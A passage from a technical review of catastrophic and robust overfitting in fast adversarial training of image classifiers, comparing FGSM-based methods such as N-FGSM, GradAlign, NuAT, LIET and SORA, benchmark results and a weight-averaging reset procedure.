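Removing the abnormal examples from training delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, so the examples seem to speed up a process that something else starts. Lin and colleagues conclude much the same, since they attribute the examples themselves to a distorted classifier.

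Some images appear to push the network towards this state more strongly than others. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) grouped the training images by gradient size and trained on each group separately. As the attack step grew, training collapsed first on the groups with large gradients. This may be related to the order that Pan found, because the cross-entropy gradient tends to be larger when the network is less confident of the correct class. However, Pan's finding concerns which images lose their robustness first, rather than which images cause the collapse.

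### Easy features as a shortcut

Observing a collapse can't show whether curvature, abnormal examples or something else came first. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tried to cause one by altering the data. They added a faint pattern to each CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\,v(y)$$

Here v(y) is the pattern for class y, made of +1s and −1s, and β is its strength. The pattern identifies the class perfectly, so ordinary training learns it quickly. But an attacker can disturb it, so it is hard to rely on alone when β is close to ε.

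FGSM training on the original images did not collapse at ε = 4/255 or 6/255. When patterns were added to the images, it collapsed if the patterns' strength, β, was close to ε. Much weaker patterns made little difference, and much stronger ones were robust enough that the network could rely on them alone. The effect also appeared on other datasets and in a larger network.

The researchers tested the network on images with the right patterns, no patterns, and patterns from the wrong classes to find out what it had learned. The main run used β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255 and collapsed around epoch 8. Before the collapse, the network used both the patterns and the original content of the images, as a PGD-trained network did throughout. Afterwards it relied only on the patterns, like an ordinarily trained network.

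Curvature rose in both FGSM and PGD training before epoch 8. It then levelled off under PGD but grew under FGSM to a final value about 100 times as high. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that combining the two kinds of feature requires a more curved function. Past a certain point, that curvature makes FGSM ineffective, and the network can then drop the features that are harder to learn.

They tested this by removing from the original images any component that overlapped with the patterns. The patterns alone could then separate the classes robustly, so the network didn't need to combine features. Curvature stayed low, and no tested combination of β and ε led to a collapse. This is the best evidence in the literature for a cause of collapse that comes before the rise in curvature.

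This explanation is less certain for unaltered photographs. Curvature follows a similar course on the original CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and filtering fine detail out of the images prevented the collapse, raising final robust accuracy from 0% to 47.0%. At ε = 16/255, robust accuracy remained at 0% even with the same filter. Fine detail can therefore contribute to the failure, but other features must also be able to cause it.

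### Does the network recognise the attack?

FGSM uses the correct label to compute each perturbation, so the perturbation could carry information about that label. A network could learn to classify using this information instead of the photograph. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this self-fitting. Lin's doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), proposes a related explanation in which the network acquires "pseudo-robust shortcuts".

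In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a network to give a chosen answer whenever a small pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. On this account, FGSM perturbations contain weak triggers for the correct classes, and part of the network specialises in responding to them.

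To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a loss term that penalized new perturbations for resembling that average. At ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10, FGSM training with a random start ended with 0% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 34.0% when the term was added. This intervention is stronger evidence than the resemblance between two kinds of failure. But the term is applied to the sign of a gradient, and the sign function's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so it is unclear from the formula how the term changes the weights. The improvement might not come from removing triggers.

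Other measurements fit the backdoor account less well. If the perturbations contained strong class triggers, perturbations for different classes should be easy to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues found that they were distinct in a robust network at epoch 5 but overlapped completely in a collapsed one at epoch 20. They argue that this is because the triggers make up only a small part of each perturbation.

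Accuracy on attacked images doesn't settle the question either. On CIFAR-100, one collapsed ResNet-18 correctly classified 39.4% of clean test images, 47.4% of images altered by FGSM, and 52.4% of images with random noise. Since random noise contains no information about the label, the higher accuracy on FGSM images doesn't show that the perturbation helped the network find the label. The network may have adapted to noisy images because it had trained on them.

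*Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) supports a broader version of the idea, in which clean and perturbed images activate different features. Its additional loss terms could prevent or induce the collapse by changing the gap between those activations. The gap is therefore a plausible part of the mechanism, whether or not the perturbation works as a trigger.

### Features that several classes share

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) attribute several failures of adversarial training to the loss of features that classes share. For example, cars and trucks both have wheels, so a wheel feature can't distinguish the two, but it helps to separate them from the other eight classes in CIFAR-10.

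To compute their score, they first measure how much each feature in the network's last layer contributes to the output for the correct class. They average these contributions over the attacked test images of each class, compute the cosine similarity between the averages for every two classes, and add up the positive values. With ten classes, the sum covers 90 ordered pairs, so the maximum is 90.

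During FGSM-type training, the score rose along with robustness, then dropped to 2.1 after the collapse. In a PGD-AT run, it fell from 25.6 at the best checkpoint to 9.0 at the last one, while robust accuracy fell only from 47.8% to 42.5%. A network can therefore lose a large share of its shared features and still be considerably robust. Wei and colleagues did not intervene on the features during single-step training, so the low score could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. They also found low scores after ordinary training, which agrees with what Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues observed, that a collapsed network resembles an ordinary one.

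### Drift that the training loss barely registers

Pan looks for the cause in the weights. If the training loss hardly changes in some direction, gradient descent does little to hold the weights in place along it, and random differences between batches can move them far. The model could lose its robustness this way without training correcting it.

To measure this, Pan took 12 pairs of checkpoints from the period around the collapse. Each pair consists of the current weights w and their moving average $\bar w$ at the same moment. He then evaluated networks on the straight line between the two:

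$$w(\alpha) = \bar w + \alpha\,(w-\bar w), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The FGSM attack was recomputed for each α. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path, so no region of high loss separates the robust average from the collapsed weights. On the six paths that ended at collapsed weights, the network still lost 69–77% of its accuracy under PGD-10, mostly beyond an α of 0.6–0.8.

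Other experiments suggest that the two states are close together. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that a few batches of PGD training allowed plain FGSM training to recover from a collapse. Zhao and colleagues restored stable training with a single epoch on clean images, but they warn that the collapse tends to recur.

The loss may be less flat than the 7.5% figure suggests. Pan trained with label smoothing of 0.4, which gives the correct class a target probability of about 0.64 instead of 1. With ten classes, the lowest possible loss is then about 1.44, while assigning every class equal probability gives a loss of 2.30. If the measured loss includes this smoothing, 7.5% of it is between an eighth and a fifth of the gap between those two values.

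Another problem is that the path begins at the averaged weights, and averaging often lowers the loss. Collapsed weights with the same loss as the averaged weights could therefore have a lower loss than the current weights had before the collapse. Pan's experiment shows that a flat path exists, but not that training followed it.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results suggest the opposite. Accuracy under FGSM doubled during the collapse they observed, and such a rise would normally come with a clear fall in the loss. Timing may explain part of the difference, since their figures cover a whole epoch, while Pan's last checkpoints come at most about 600 batches after the collapse. Label smoothing may also contribute, because it can let accuracy rise a good deal with little change in the loss.

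### Why resetting to a robust average does not rescue FGSM

The averaged weights remained robust in Pan's plain FGSM run, so Pan tried copying them back into the network and continuing training whenever validation accuracy under PGD-10 fell more than 8 points below its best value. With these resets, plain FGSM training ended at 38.3% under AutoAttack, about the same as the benchmark's FGSM runs, which use averaged weights without a reset. Pulling the weights continuously towards their average instead ended at 0%. However, resets do rescue Pan's own single-step method, which adds loss terms that tie the outputs for clean and perturbed images together.

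The lag of the average explains part of the puzzle. With a decay of 0.9995, weights from the last 100 updates make up only 5% of the average, and those from the last 600 about 26%. The average would therefore stay close to the old, robust weights for a while after any sudden change. Weights from after the change make up 68% of the average after six epochs and 99% after 24. The average's robustness during the event is therefore weak evidence of where continued training will lead.

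Longer records show mixed results for weight averaging. Pan and Yao's benchmark includes 11 CIFAR-10 runs in which the current weights collapsed. The averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of these runs and did not collapse within 100 epochs in the other seven. If those seven runs continued long enough after the current weights collapsed, averaging must have done more than preserve old weights. On CIFAR-100, however, the averaged weights eventually collapsed in all nine runs for which Pan could recover the timing.

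Pan attributes averaging's failure to rescue plain FGSM to a persistent bias that keeps pushing the weights, and therefore their average, in a harmful direction. This weakens his general account, because his argument that averaging removes the drift assumes no persistent bias. By his own description, that assumption fails for plain FGSM, the method on which he made the checkpoint and interpolation measurements.

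The argument also has a mathematical gap. Pan states that the squared displacement of the weights grows in proportion to the number of updates T, while that of their running average shrinks in proportion to 1/T. These claims can't both hold for the same random walk. If the displacement is a sum of independent random steps, its plain average also moves away, with a mean squared displacement about a third as large. If the displacement instead fluctuates around a fixed point, the average settles, but the weights don't drift away either.

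A small, steady push on the weights fits plain FGSM better than random wandering does, because all three seeds collapsed within the same three epochs. The shared learning-rate schedule could also explain that timing. A reset moves the weights back but doesn't remove the push. In the example with one direction, the push comes from the training loss, which falls as the curve gets steeper.

### Which explanations can be true together?

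Most of these accounts describe different stages of one process. Competing features could make the loss more curved, which would cause some FGSM steps to lower the loss. Training on the resulting images would increase the curvature further until the attack became useless. The network could then abandon features it needs only for robustness, including those that several classes share. Drift describes the path of the weights throughout this process, so it can be compatible with an explanation based on features.

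There are two real conflicts. Pan treats the FGSM attack after the collapse as having almost no effect, so that the network trains on practically clean images, while the backdoor account says that the perturbation actively supplies the label. The accounts also differ on whether lowering the training loss drives the collapse or whether the weights wander into it. A third uncertainty is whether losing shared features helps to cause the collapse or only follows from it. The following experiments would help to decide:

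| Experiment | One possible result | The opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy FGSM perturbations from one class onto grey images and images of other classes | Predictions follow the perturbation, which favours a backdoor | Predictions ignore it, which favours an ineffective attack |
| Measure the loss without label smoothing from the current weights just before the collapse to those just after | The loss falls clearly, which favours a systematic push | The loss stays flat, which favours drift |
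| Restart plain FGSM from one robust average with several data orders | The weights move in similar directions, which favours a systematic push | The directions are unrelated, which favours drift |
| Preserve shared features during FGSM training without otherwise changing the attack | The collapse does not occur, so their loss helps to cause it | The collapse still occurs, so their loss is probably a consequence |

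The first two need only saved checkpoints and no further training.

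## Which tricks prevent the sudden loss, and what do they cost?

Most remedies for catastrophic overfitting keep the single gradient step but change things such as its starting point, its length, or the loss that the network minimises. On CIFAR-10, the best of them come within about half a percentage point of multi-step training's accuracy under AutoAttack and take less than half the time. Some of them fail badly on other datasets or networks.

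### Free adversarial training and the random start

Shafahi and colleagues introduced Free adversarial training in 2019. One backward pass can produce the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, so the attack and the weight update can share it. The method repeats three steps m times on each batch:

1. Run one forward-backward pass on the perturbed images.
2. Move the perturbation of every colour value by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it to ±ε.
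3. Update the weights with the gradients from the same pass.

Each new batch starts with the previous batch's perturbation. Shafahi and colleagues also divided the number of epochs by m, so a run needs no more passes than ordinary training. Training still took over ten hours on CIFAR-10 and two days on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs.

Free training produced robust networks when plain FGSM training did not. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that the starting point made the difference. A perturbation left over from other images has no special relevance to the new ones, so perhaps any start other than zero would do. They tried a random one:

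$$\delta_0 \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon), \qquad \delta = \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_0 + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta_0,y)),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

The literature calls this method FGSM-RS. The team trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested with 50-step PGD and ten restarts:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
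| FGSM from zero | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from zero, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 7.9 |
| Start from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.0% | 42.4% | 12.2 |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
| PGD-AT with seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

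The random start did slightly better than the leftover perturbation, which supports the suspicion. The step size leaves little room for error, though. A step of 10/255 gave the best FGSM result, but a step of 16/255, which always ends at the limit of ±ε, led to a collapse.

All these runs use two speed-ups from DAWNBench, a competition for fast and low-cost training. A cyclic learning rate rises and then falls during one short run, so the network needs fewer epochs. Half precision stores many numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, which makes the arithmetic faster. These two general methods account for most of the gain in speed. With the new settings, PGD-AT took 69 minutes, down from 4,966 in the original publication, and Free training took 21, down from 785, although the older runs also used different networks. Replacing seven-step PGD with FGSM then made training about 5.6 times faster.

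With the same speed-ups, PGD-AT was 4.6 points more robust than the best FGSM run. Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM with a random start is as effective as PGD training, which is true if the comparison is with the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had published. The practical gain was still large. Their fastest recipe reached 45% on CIFAR-10 in six minutes, and on ImageNet they reached 43% at ε = 2/255 in 12 hours, compared with 50 hours for Free training.

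### More noise and no clipping

The random start delays the collapse but doesn't reliably prevent it. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) traced part of the trouble to clipping. Clipping cancels some of the attack, and it cancels more as the noise grows. Suppose the noise shifts a colour value by a random amount between −ε and ε, and FGSM then pushes the value up by ε. If the noise was −ε/2, the value can move the full distance, but if it was +ε/2, the value can move only half of it before reaching the limit. Averaged over all starting points, the step moves the value by three quarters of its length. If the noise ranged from −2ε to 2ε and the final perturbation were still clipped to ±ε, the step would change that perturbation by only half its length on average.

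Their method, N-FGSM, drops the clipping and treats the noise as data augmentation, much like random cropping. The attack then starts from the noisy image:

$$x_{\text{aug}} = x + \eta, \quad \eta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-k,k), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x_{\text{aug}} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_{\text{aug}},y)\big)$$

With the default k = 2ε, a colour value can change by up to 3ε, or 24/255 in the usual setting. The method needs the same two passes per batch as FGSM.

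Larger perturbations alone don't explain why N-FGSM works. When de Jorge and colleagues lengthened the FGSM step without adding noise, robust accuracy stayed at zero. With noise of size k = ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD, but a step of 1.5ε caused a collapse, so a longer step needs more noise. Noise also lowers clean accuracy much less than an equally large change along the gradient, so N-FGSM keeps a clean accuracy similar to that of methods with smaller perturbations. De Jorge and colleagues found that the loss around the images remained smooth, and they suggest that strong noise regularises the network indirectly.

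On ImageNet at ε = 6/255, N-FGSM reached 17.1% accuracy under PGD attack, compared with 16.5% for FGSM with a random start and 0.1% for plain FGSM. At ε = 2/255, no method collapsed, and plain FGSM scored slightly higher than N-FGSM (38.2% against 38.1%). The default noise failed in a few cases. A wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255 needed a noise level of k = 4ε, and the largest perturbations on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, required a shorter step. N-FGSM also fell further behind PGD-10 training as ε grew.

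### Keeping gradients aligned

GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, acts directly on curvature. It adds the penalty λ(1 − A) to the FGSM loss, where A is their measure of gradient alignment and λ sets the penalty's strength. Weight updates are slow because the penalty is computed from gradients, so the code has to differentiate through a gradient calculation. Pass counts understate the extra time. *SORA* lists three forward and two backward passes for GradAlign, only one more than for FGSM, but Pan and Yao measured a training time 2.8 times as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took 35,944 seconds despite being a single-step method, compared with 28,575 seconds for PGD-AT.

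The weight λ also needs tuning. De Jorge and colleagues had to change it for each ε. They found no competitive setting for a wide ResNet on SVHN at ε of 6/255 or more, where some or all runs in each configuration ended close to a constant classifier. ELLE, a method with a similar aim, penalises departures from a linear loss and avoids GradAlign's long training times on CIFAR-10.

### Starting from earlier perturbations

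FGSM-PGI, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces the random starting perturbation with one based on information from earlier in training. This perturbation already points in a harmful direction, so one further gradient step does more. The method also penalises the distance between the network's outputs before and after the step, which discourages sharp changes in between.

This start takes a lot of memory. On CIFAR-10, FGSM-PGI used 2.54 GB at its peak, compared with 1.39 GB for FGSM, and on Tiny-ImageNet 18.57 GB compared with 4.56 GB. An array with one 32-bit number for every colour value in the training set takes about 0.6 GB for CIFAR-10 and 4.8 GB for Tiny-ImageNet. The additional memory would hold two or three such arrays, which suggests that the code keeps a separate record for every training image. If so, memory use grows with the number and size of the images.

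A related group of methods starts from universal perturbations, each of which works on many images. FGSM-UAP, the simplest of these methods, needed only 1.40 GB of memory on CIFAR-10 and scored half a point lower than FGSM-PGI under AutoAttack.

### Penalising changes in the output

Sriramanan and colleagues introduced NuAT in 2021. For each batch, it subtracts the network's outputs on the perturbed images from its outputs on the clean ones, which gives a matrix with one row per image and one column per class. It then adds the matrix's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to the loss.

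Suppose perturbations change a two-class model's outputs by (3, 0) for one image and (0, 3) for another. The singular values are then 3 and 3, and the penalty is 6. If both outputs change by (3, 0), the singular values are 4.24 and 0, and the penalty is 4.24, although the total squared change is 18 in both cases. For a given total size, the penalty is therefore lowest when the changes are concentrated in one direction, which is the reverse of Pan's description of the norm as a penalty on changes that concentrate in a few directions. The penalty shrinks the changes overall and favours those that remain similar across images.

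LIET, from Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), removes label information during training. This fits the self-fitting explanation of the collapse, in which the network learns to predict the label from the FGSM perturbation. On CIFAR-10, LIET took about 30% longer than FGSM and used hardly any more memory.

### Adjusting the step to the curvature

When a single step overshoots the maximum of the loss, a shorter one could land closer to it. SORA, a method from 2026, estimates the right length by comparing two slopes. Let g be the gradient where the step starts, p its sign, and g′ the gradient where the step ends. The ratio

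$$v = \frac{p^{\top} g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

compares the slope of the loss along the step at its end with the slope at its start. A linear loss gives v = 1. At v = 0 the step has ended exactly at the peak, and a negative v means that it went too far. If the loss is quadratic and the step had length α, the peak lies at

$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{\alpha}{1-v}$$

In the earlier one-direction example, the loss changes by δ − 2δ²/ε with ε = 8, so the slope is 1 at the start and −3 at δ = 8. This gives v = −3 and a best step of 8/4 = 2, which is where the loss actually peaks.

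The estimate requires almost no extra computation, because the weight update already propagates gradients backwards for the perturbed image, and the code only has to continue them through the first layer to the pixels. *SORA* applies a moving average of v from past batches to the next batch. It fixes the numerator at 0.02 (about 5/255), which makes the formula an approximate rule, and caps the step at 2ε. Each colour value then gets its own random step between zero and α*.

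On CIFAR-10, the rule almost always set the step to the longest permitted length, so the method amounted to FGSM with random step lengths. Unsurprisingly, it scored the same as N-FGSM under AutoAttack (43.97% and 43.96%). The rule mattered more on PathMNIST, a collection of small medical images on which single-step training collapses easily. Removing the rule lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 17.2%, while clamping the step size instead lowered it to 34.1%. Removing the random step lengths changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is weak support for the paper's argument that varied perturbations are essential.

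### Twenty methods under the same conditions

Papers on fast training often use different networks, schedules and data, so their scores are hard to compare. The FastAT Benchmark, from Pan and Yao, reimplements more than twenty methods in one codebase. Every method trains a ResNet-18 on the two CIFAR datasets and a close variant, PreActResNet-18, on Tiny-ImageNet, with ε = 8/255 and no extra data. Training lasts 100 epochs at a batch size of 128. The benchmark also applies weight averaging and label smoothing to all single-step methods. The final evaluation uses the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images.

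The table shows the mean and standard deviation of accuracy under AutoAttack over three random seeds. PGD-AT with weight averaging is the multi-step reference.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Seconds on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 1,996 | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 14.87 ± 3.77 |
| Free | 44.34 ± 0.17 | 1,979 | 21.76 ± 0.25 | 13.51 ± 0.12 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 1,902 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 |
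| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 1,941 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 18.79 ± 0.08 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 5,612 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 17.87 ± 0.19 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 2,943 | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 18.81 ± 0.21 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 ± 0.38 | 1,824 | 26.20 ± 0.26 | 18.74 ± 0.11 |
| GAT | 49.15 ± 0.15 | 2,876 | 22.06 ± 0.08 | 11.33 ± 0.06 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 2,647 | 26.29 ± 0.16 | 19.55 ± 0.11 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 2,605 | 26.64 ± 0.13 | 19.88 ± 0.09 |
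| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 2,937 | 14.41 ± 3.29 | 10.20 ± 0.44 |
| PGD-AT with averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 7,027 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 |

FGSM-RS-CS (2023) is a variant of the random start designed to make convergence smoother. GAT resembles NuAT but penalises the ordinary squared distance between outputs.

Better noise improves results with the least extra training time. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM beats the random start (FGSM-RS) by 4.7 points in practically the same time, and FGSM-RS-CS beats it by 5.5 points. LIET and FGSM-PGI gain a little over one point more than FGSM-RS-CS but take about 40% longer. Time differences of around 100 seconds are not meaningful, since plain FGSM took longer than FGSM-RS even though FGSM-RS does slightly more work. With only three seeds, the order of LIET, FGSM-PGI and NuAT on CIFAR-10 is also uncertain.

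The benchmark keeps the best checkpoint from each run, so a run can score well in this table even if it didn't stay robust to the end. Plain FGSM collapsed on all three seeds when Pan retrained it with the same settings, yet it scores 37% here, with a clean accuracy of 69%. These figures are close to those of the FGSM run that Wong and colleagues stopped early.

Checkpoint selection can also keep a model that only looks robust. On CIFAR-10, ELLE's robust accuracy had a mean of 32.5% and a standard deviation of 25.3, which would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Under PGD-10, the attack used for selection, the mean was 50.7% and the standard deviation only 3.5, so the failure was hardly visible.

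Adding a penalty to N-FGSM doesn't always help. Lin and colleagues proposed AAER, a loss term that discourages abnormal examples. Combined with N-FGSM's noise, it scored 47.4% on CIFAR-10, slightly less than N-FGSM alone. But de Jorge and colleagues raised accuracy under PGD at ε = 10/255 from 41.6% to 45.0% by combining N-FGSM with GAT's penalty.

Pan and Yao say that the methods rank in broadly the same order on all three datasets, but NuAT is an exception. It scores highest of the fast methods on CIFAR-10 but below plain FGSM on the other two. GAT also drops sharply, to 11% on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan and Yao point to the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. This could explain part of GAT's result, since its clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet is high at 57%, but not NuAT's, since its clean accuracy there is only 27%.

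### Resetting the weights to their average

All the methods so far try to prevent the collapse. Pan's reset to the averaged weights waits for its first signs instead. It can work only if the average is still robust at that moment, so Pan built a training method for which this usually holds. Its loss is

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \frac{\gamma}{B}\,\|Z_c - Z_a\|_{*} + m\,\|z_c - z_a\|_2^2$$

Here $z_c$ and $z_a$ are the network's outputs for the clean and the perturbed image, and $Z_c$ and $Z_a$ collect them for a batch of B images. The nuclear norm, marked by the star, comes from NuAT. The squared distance follows an idea from FGSM-PGI, but measures the change from the clean image rather than from the attack's starting point. As in TRADES, the loss uses the correct label only for the clean image. Both weights, γ and m, rise during training.

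The reset procedure runs once per epoch:

1. Measure the accuracy of the current weights under PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images.
2. Subtract the result from the best value so far.
3. If the difference exceeds 8 points, replace the current weights with their moving average and continue training.
4. After a reset, wait at least three epochs before the next one, and stop after five resets in total.

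The waiting period is necessary because the average is usually somewhat less accurate than the earlier peak, so the difference can stay above 8 points right after a reset. The limit of five prevents endless resets to an average that is getting worse. The procedure needs no extra computation if a project already runs this validation test. Otherwise, the test adds about a tenth to the number of passes in FGSM training. Pan's loss takes more computation than the reset because it needs a third forward pass. A run with this loss took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7–0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass methods and about two hours for PGD-AT.

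Pan chose the threshold from training records. Over 600 epochs of runs that stayed robust, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its previous best, whereas the first bad epoch of every collapse showed a drop of at least 9.6. In one seed, the procedure caught the first bad epoch with a threshold of 8 points, and the run ended at 50.61% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, it reacted one epoch later and the run ended at 7.94%. Lower thresholds are safer. The results hardly changed at 5 points, and at 3 points several unnecessary resets reduced accuracy only slightly.

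Several control experiments support the claim that the reset itself rescues the run:

| What Pan did instead | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Reset once at epoch 18, without any trigger | 49.99% |
| Pulled the weights gently towards the average throughout | 50.1–50.5% on four seeds, 7.1% on one |
| Pulled them 2.5 times as hard | 8.2% |
| Switched to a different loss when the trigger fired, without a reset | 7.1% |

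The single reset requires knowing in advance when a run will collapse, so it is useful only as a control. The gentle pull failed on one seed whose run deteriorated slowly, because its trigger, which compared the network's outputs, never fired.

Pan's method with the reset averaged 50.45% on CIFAR-10 over four seeds, and none collapsed, whereas two of the four collapsed without it. This is weaker evidence than Pan's conclusion that the reset removes the risk, because only one of the four protected runs needed any resets (the paper gives the number of resets as both three and four). The other seed that had collapsed without protection survived without a reset, so something else must have changed. Pan notes elsewhere that even adding measurements to a run can change its random numbers, and therefore which seeds collapse.

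The procedure also can't detect the original failure of that other seed, the run described earlier that still looked robust on the validation images but failed on the test set. Pan acknowledges this limit and calculates that four successes in a row are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the reset never took place in the reported runs, so it can't explain the scores of 27.15% and 20.47%, which are higher than those of every method in the benchmark. These scores come from the loss and its tuning. On CIFAR-100, the method reached only 11.2% with γ = 4, the value for CIFAR-10, but 27.15% with γ = 1.25 and a larger m. NuAT may therefore fail on the harder datasets because its penalty is too large. Pan compared his tuned method with the benchmark's published results and did not retune the others. His half-point lead over LIET on CIFAR-100 is small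 enough that unequal tuning could account for it.

### What another group found

Chao Pan is the first author of the benchmark, LIET, the universal-perturbation methods and the reset, so tests from other groups carry additional weight. *SORA*, from a group at Sharif University of Technology, includes three-seed tests of many of the same methods, though not of LIET, FGSM-PGI or the reset. These are the AutoAttack results for ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255:

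| Method | CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao | CIFAR-10, *SORA* | CIFAR-100, Pan and Yao | CIFAR-100, *SORA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 44.34 ± 0.17 | 42.10 ± 0.39 | 21.76 ± 0.25 | 19.47 ± 0.14 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 14.15 ± 20.01 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 43.96 ± 0.31 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 21.81 ± 0.06 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 42.49 ± 0.05 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 20.97 ± 0.17 |
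| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 40.33 ± 0.13 | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 19.69 ± 0.39 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 18.60 ± 19.21 | 14.41 ± 3.29 | 22.19 ± 0.08 |

*SORA* followed the training setup of Wong and colleagues, which may explain why most of its scores are a few points lower. In both sets of tests, N-FGSM was stable on these datasets and a random start alone was unreliable. The two sets differ sharply on NuAT, which was unstable on CIFAR-10 and the most robust single-step method on CIFAR-100 in the second set. Harder data alone therefore can't explain NuAT's failures, and its success seems to depend on how its penalty fits the other training settings.

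The second set also needs some caution because the group was testing its own method against competitors. One row appears to contain an error, because AAER's mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 23.1% under PGD-10 but 44.0% under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. With a wide ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet, SORA reached 14.3% and N-FGSM 16.6%, so the claim that SORA matches or beats the best fast methods everywhere is too strong.

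Whether a trick works depends on the network as well as the dataset. ZeroGrad, which ignores pixels with very small gradients, reached 42.6% with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but 0% with a wide ResNet. GradAlign worked with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 but averaged 7.7% with the wide ResNet.

The methods differed most clearly on PathMNIST, where ResNet-18 scored 0.7% under AutoAttack with GradAlign, 9.2% with N-FGSM, 36.2% with ELLE and 38.9% with SORA. *SORA* reports a search for better settings for the older methods, which found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets. Two-step PGD training reached 42.4% with ResNet-18, and it beat every single-step method on PathMNIST with all four convolutional networks tested. It needs three forward-backward passes per batch, one more than FGSM. However, de Jorge and colleagues saw the same kind of collapse in two-step training at larger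 ε.

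## Which ordinary training settings change robustness most?

Multi-step training seldom collapses suddenly, but the model is usually less robust at the end of a long run than at its peak. The size of this drop depends partly on ordinary settings such as learning rate, batch size and weight decay. Some of these change robust accuracy by several points while barely affecting clean accuracy, so researchers who track only clean accuracy will miss a bad choice.

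### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a wide ResNet. They trained for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first reduction, robust accuracy on the test set jumped to 56.8% under PGD-10. From then on it only fell, to 48.6% at the end, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They found the same pattern on three other datasets:

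| Dataset and ε | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% → 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% → 54.1% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% → 90.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% → 49.5% |

On the first three datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly as robustness fell. On ImageNet, both fell, and robust accuracy had a standard deviation of almost nine points over the last five epochs, so general instability probably explains part of the drop.

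Single-step training can also suffer from robust overfitting. With a random start and a step of 7/255, FGSM training avoided catastrophic overfitting, but its robust accuracy still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%. Rice and colleagues point out that a stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting, whereas robust overfitting shows up only on images the network has not trained on.

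The remedy is therefore to choose the checkpoint using held-out images. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them after every epoch and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on them. For a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this checkpoint reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint chosen using the test set itself. Early stopping also made PGD-AT as robust as TRADES, whose original code already stopped early.

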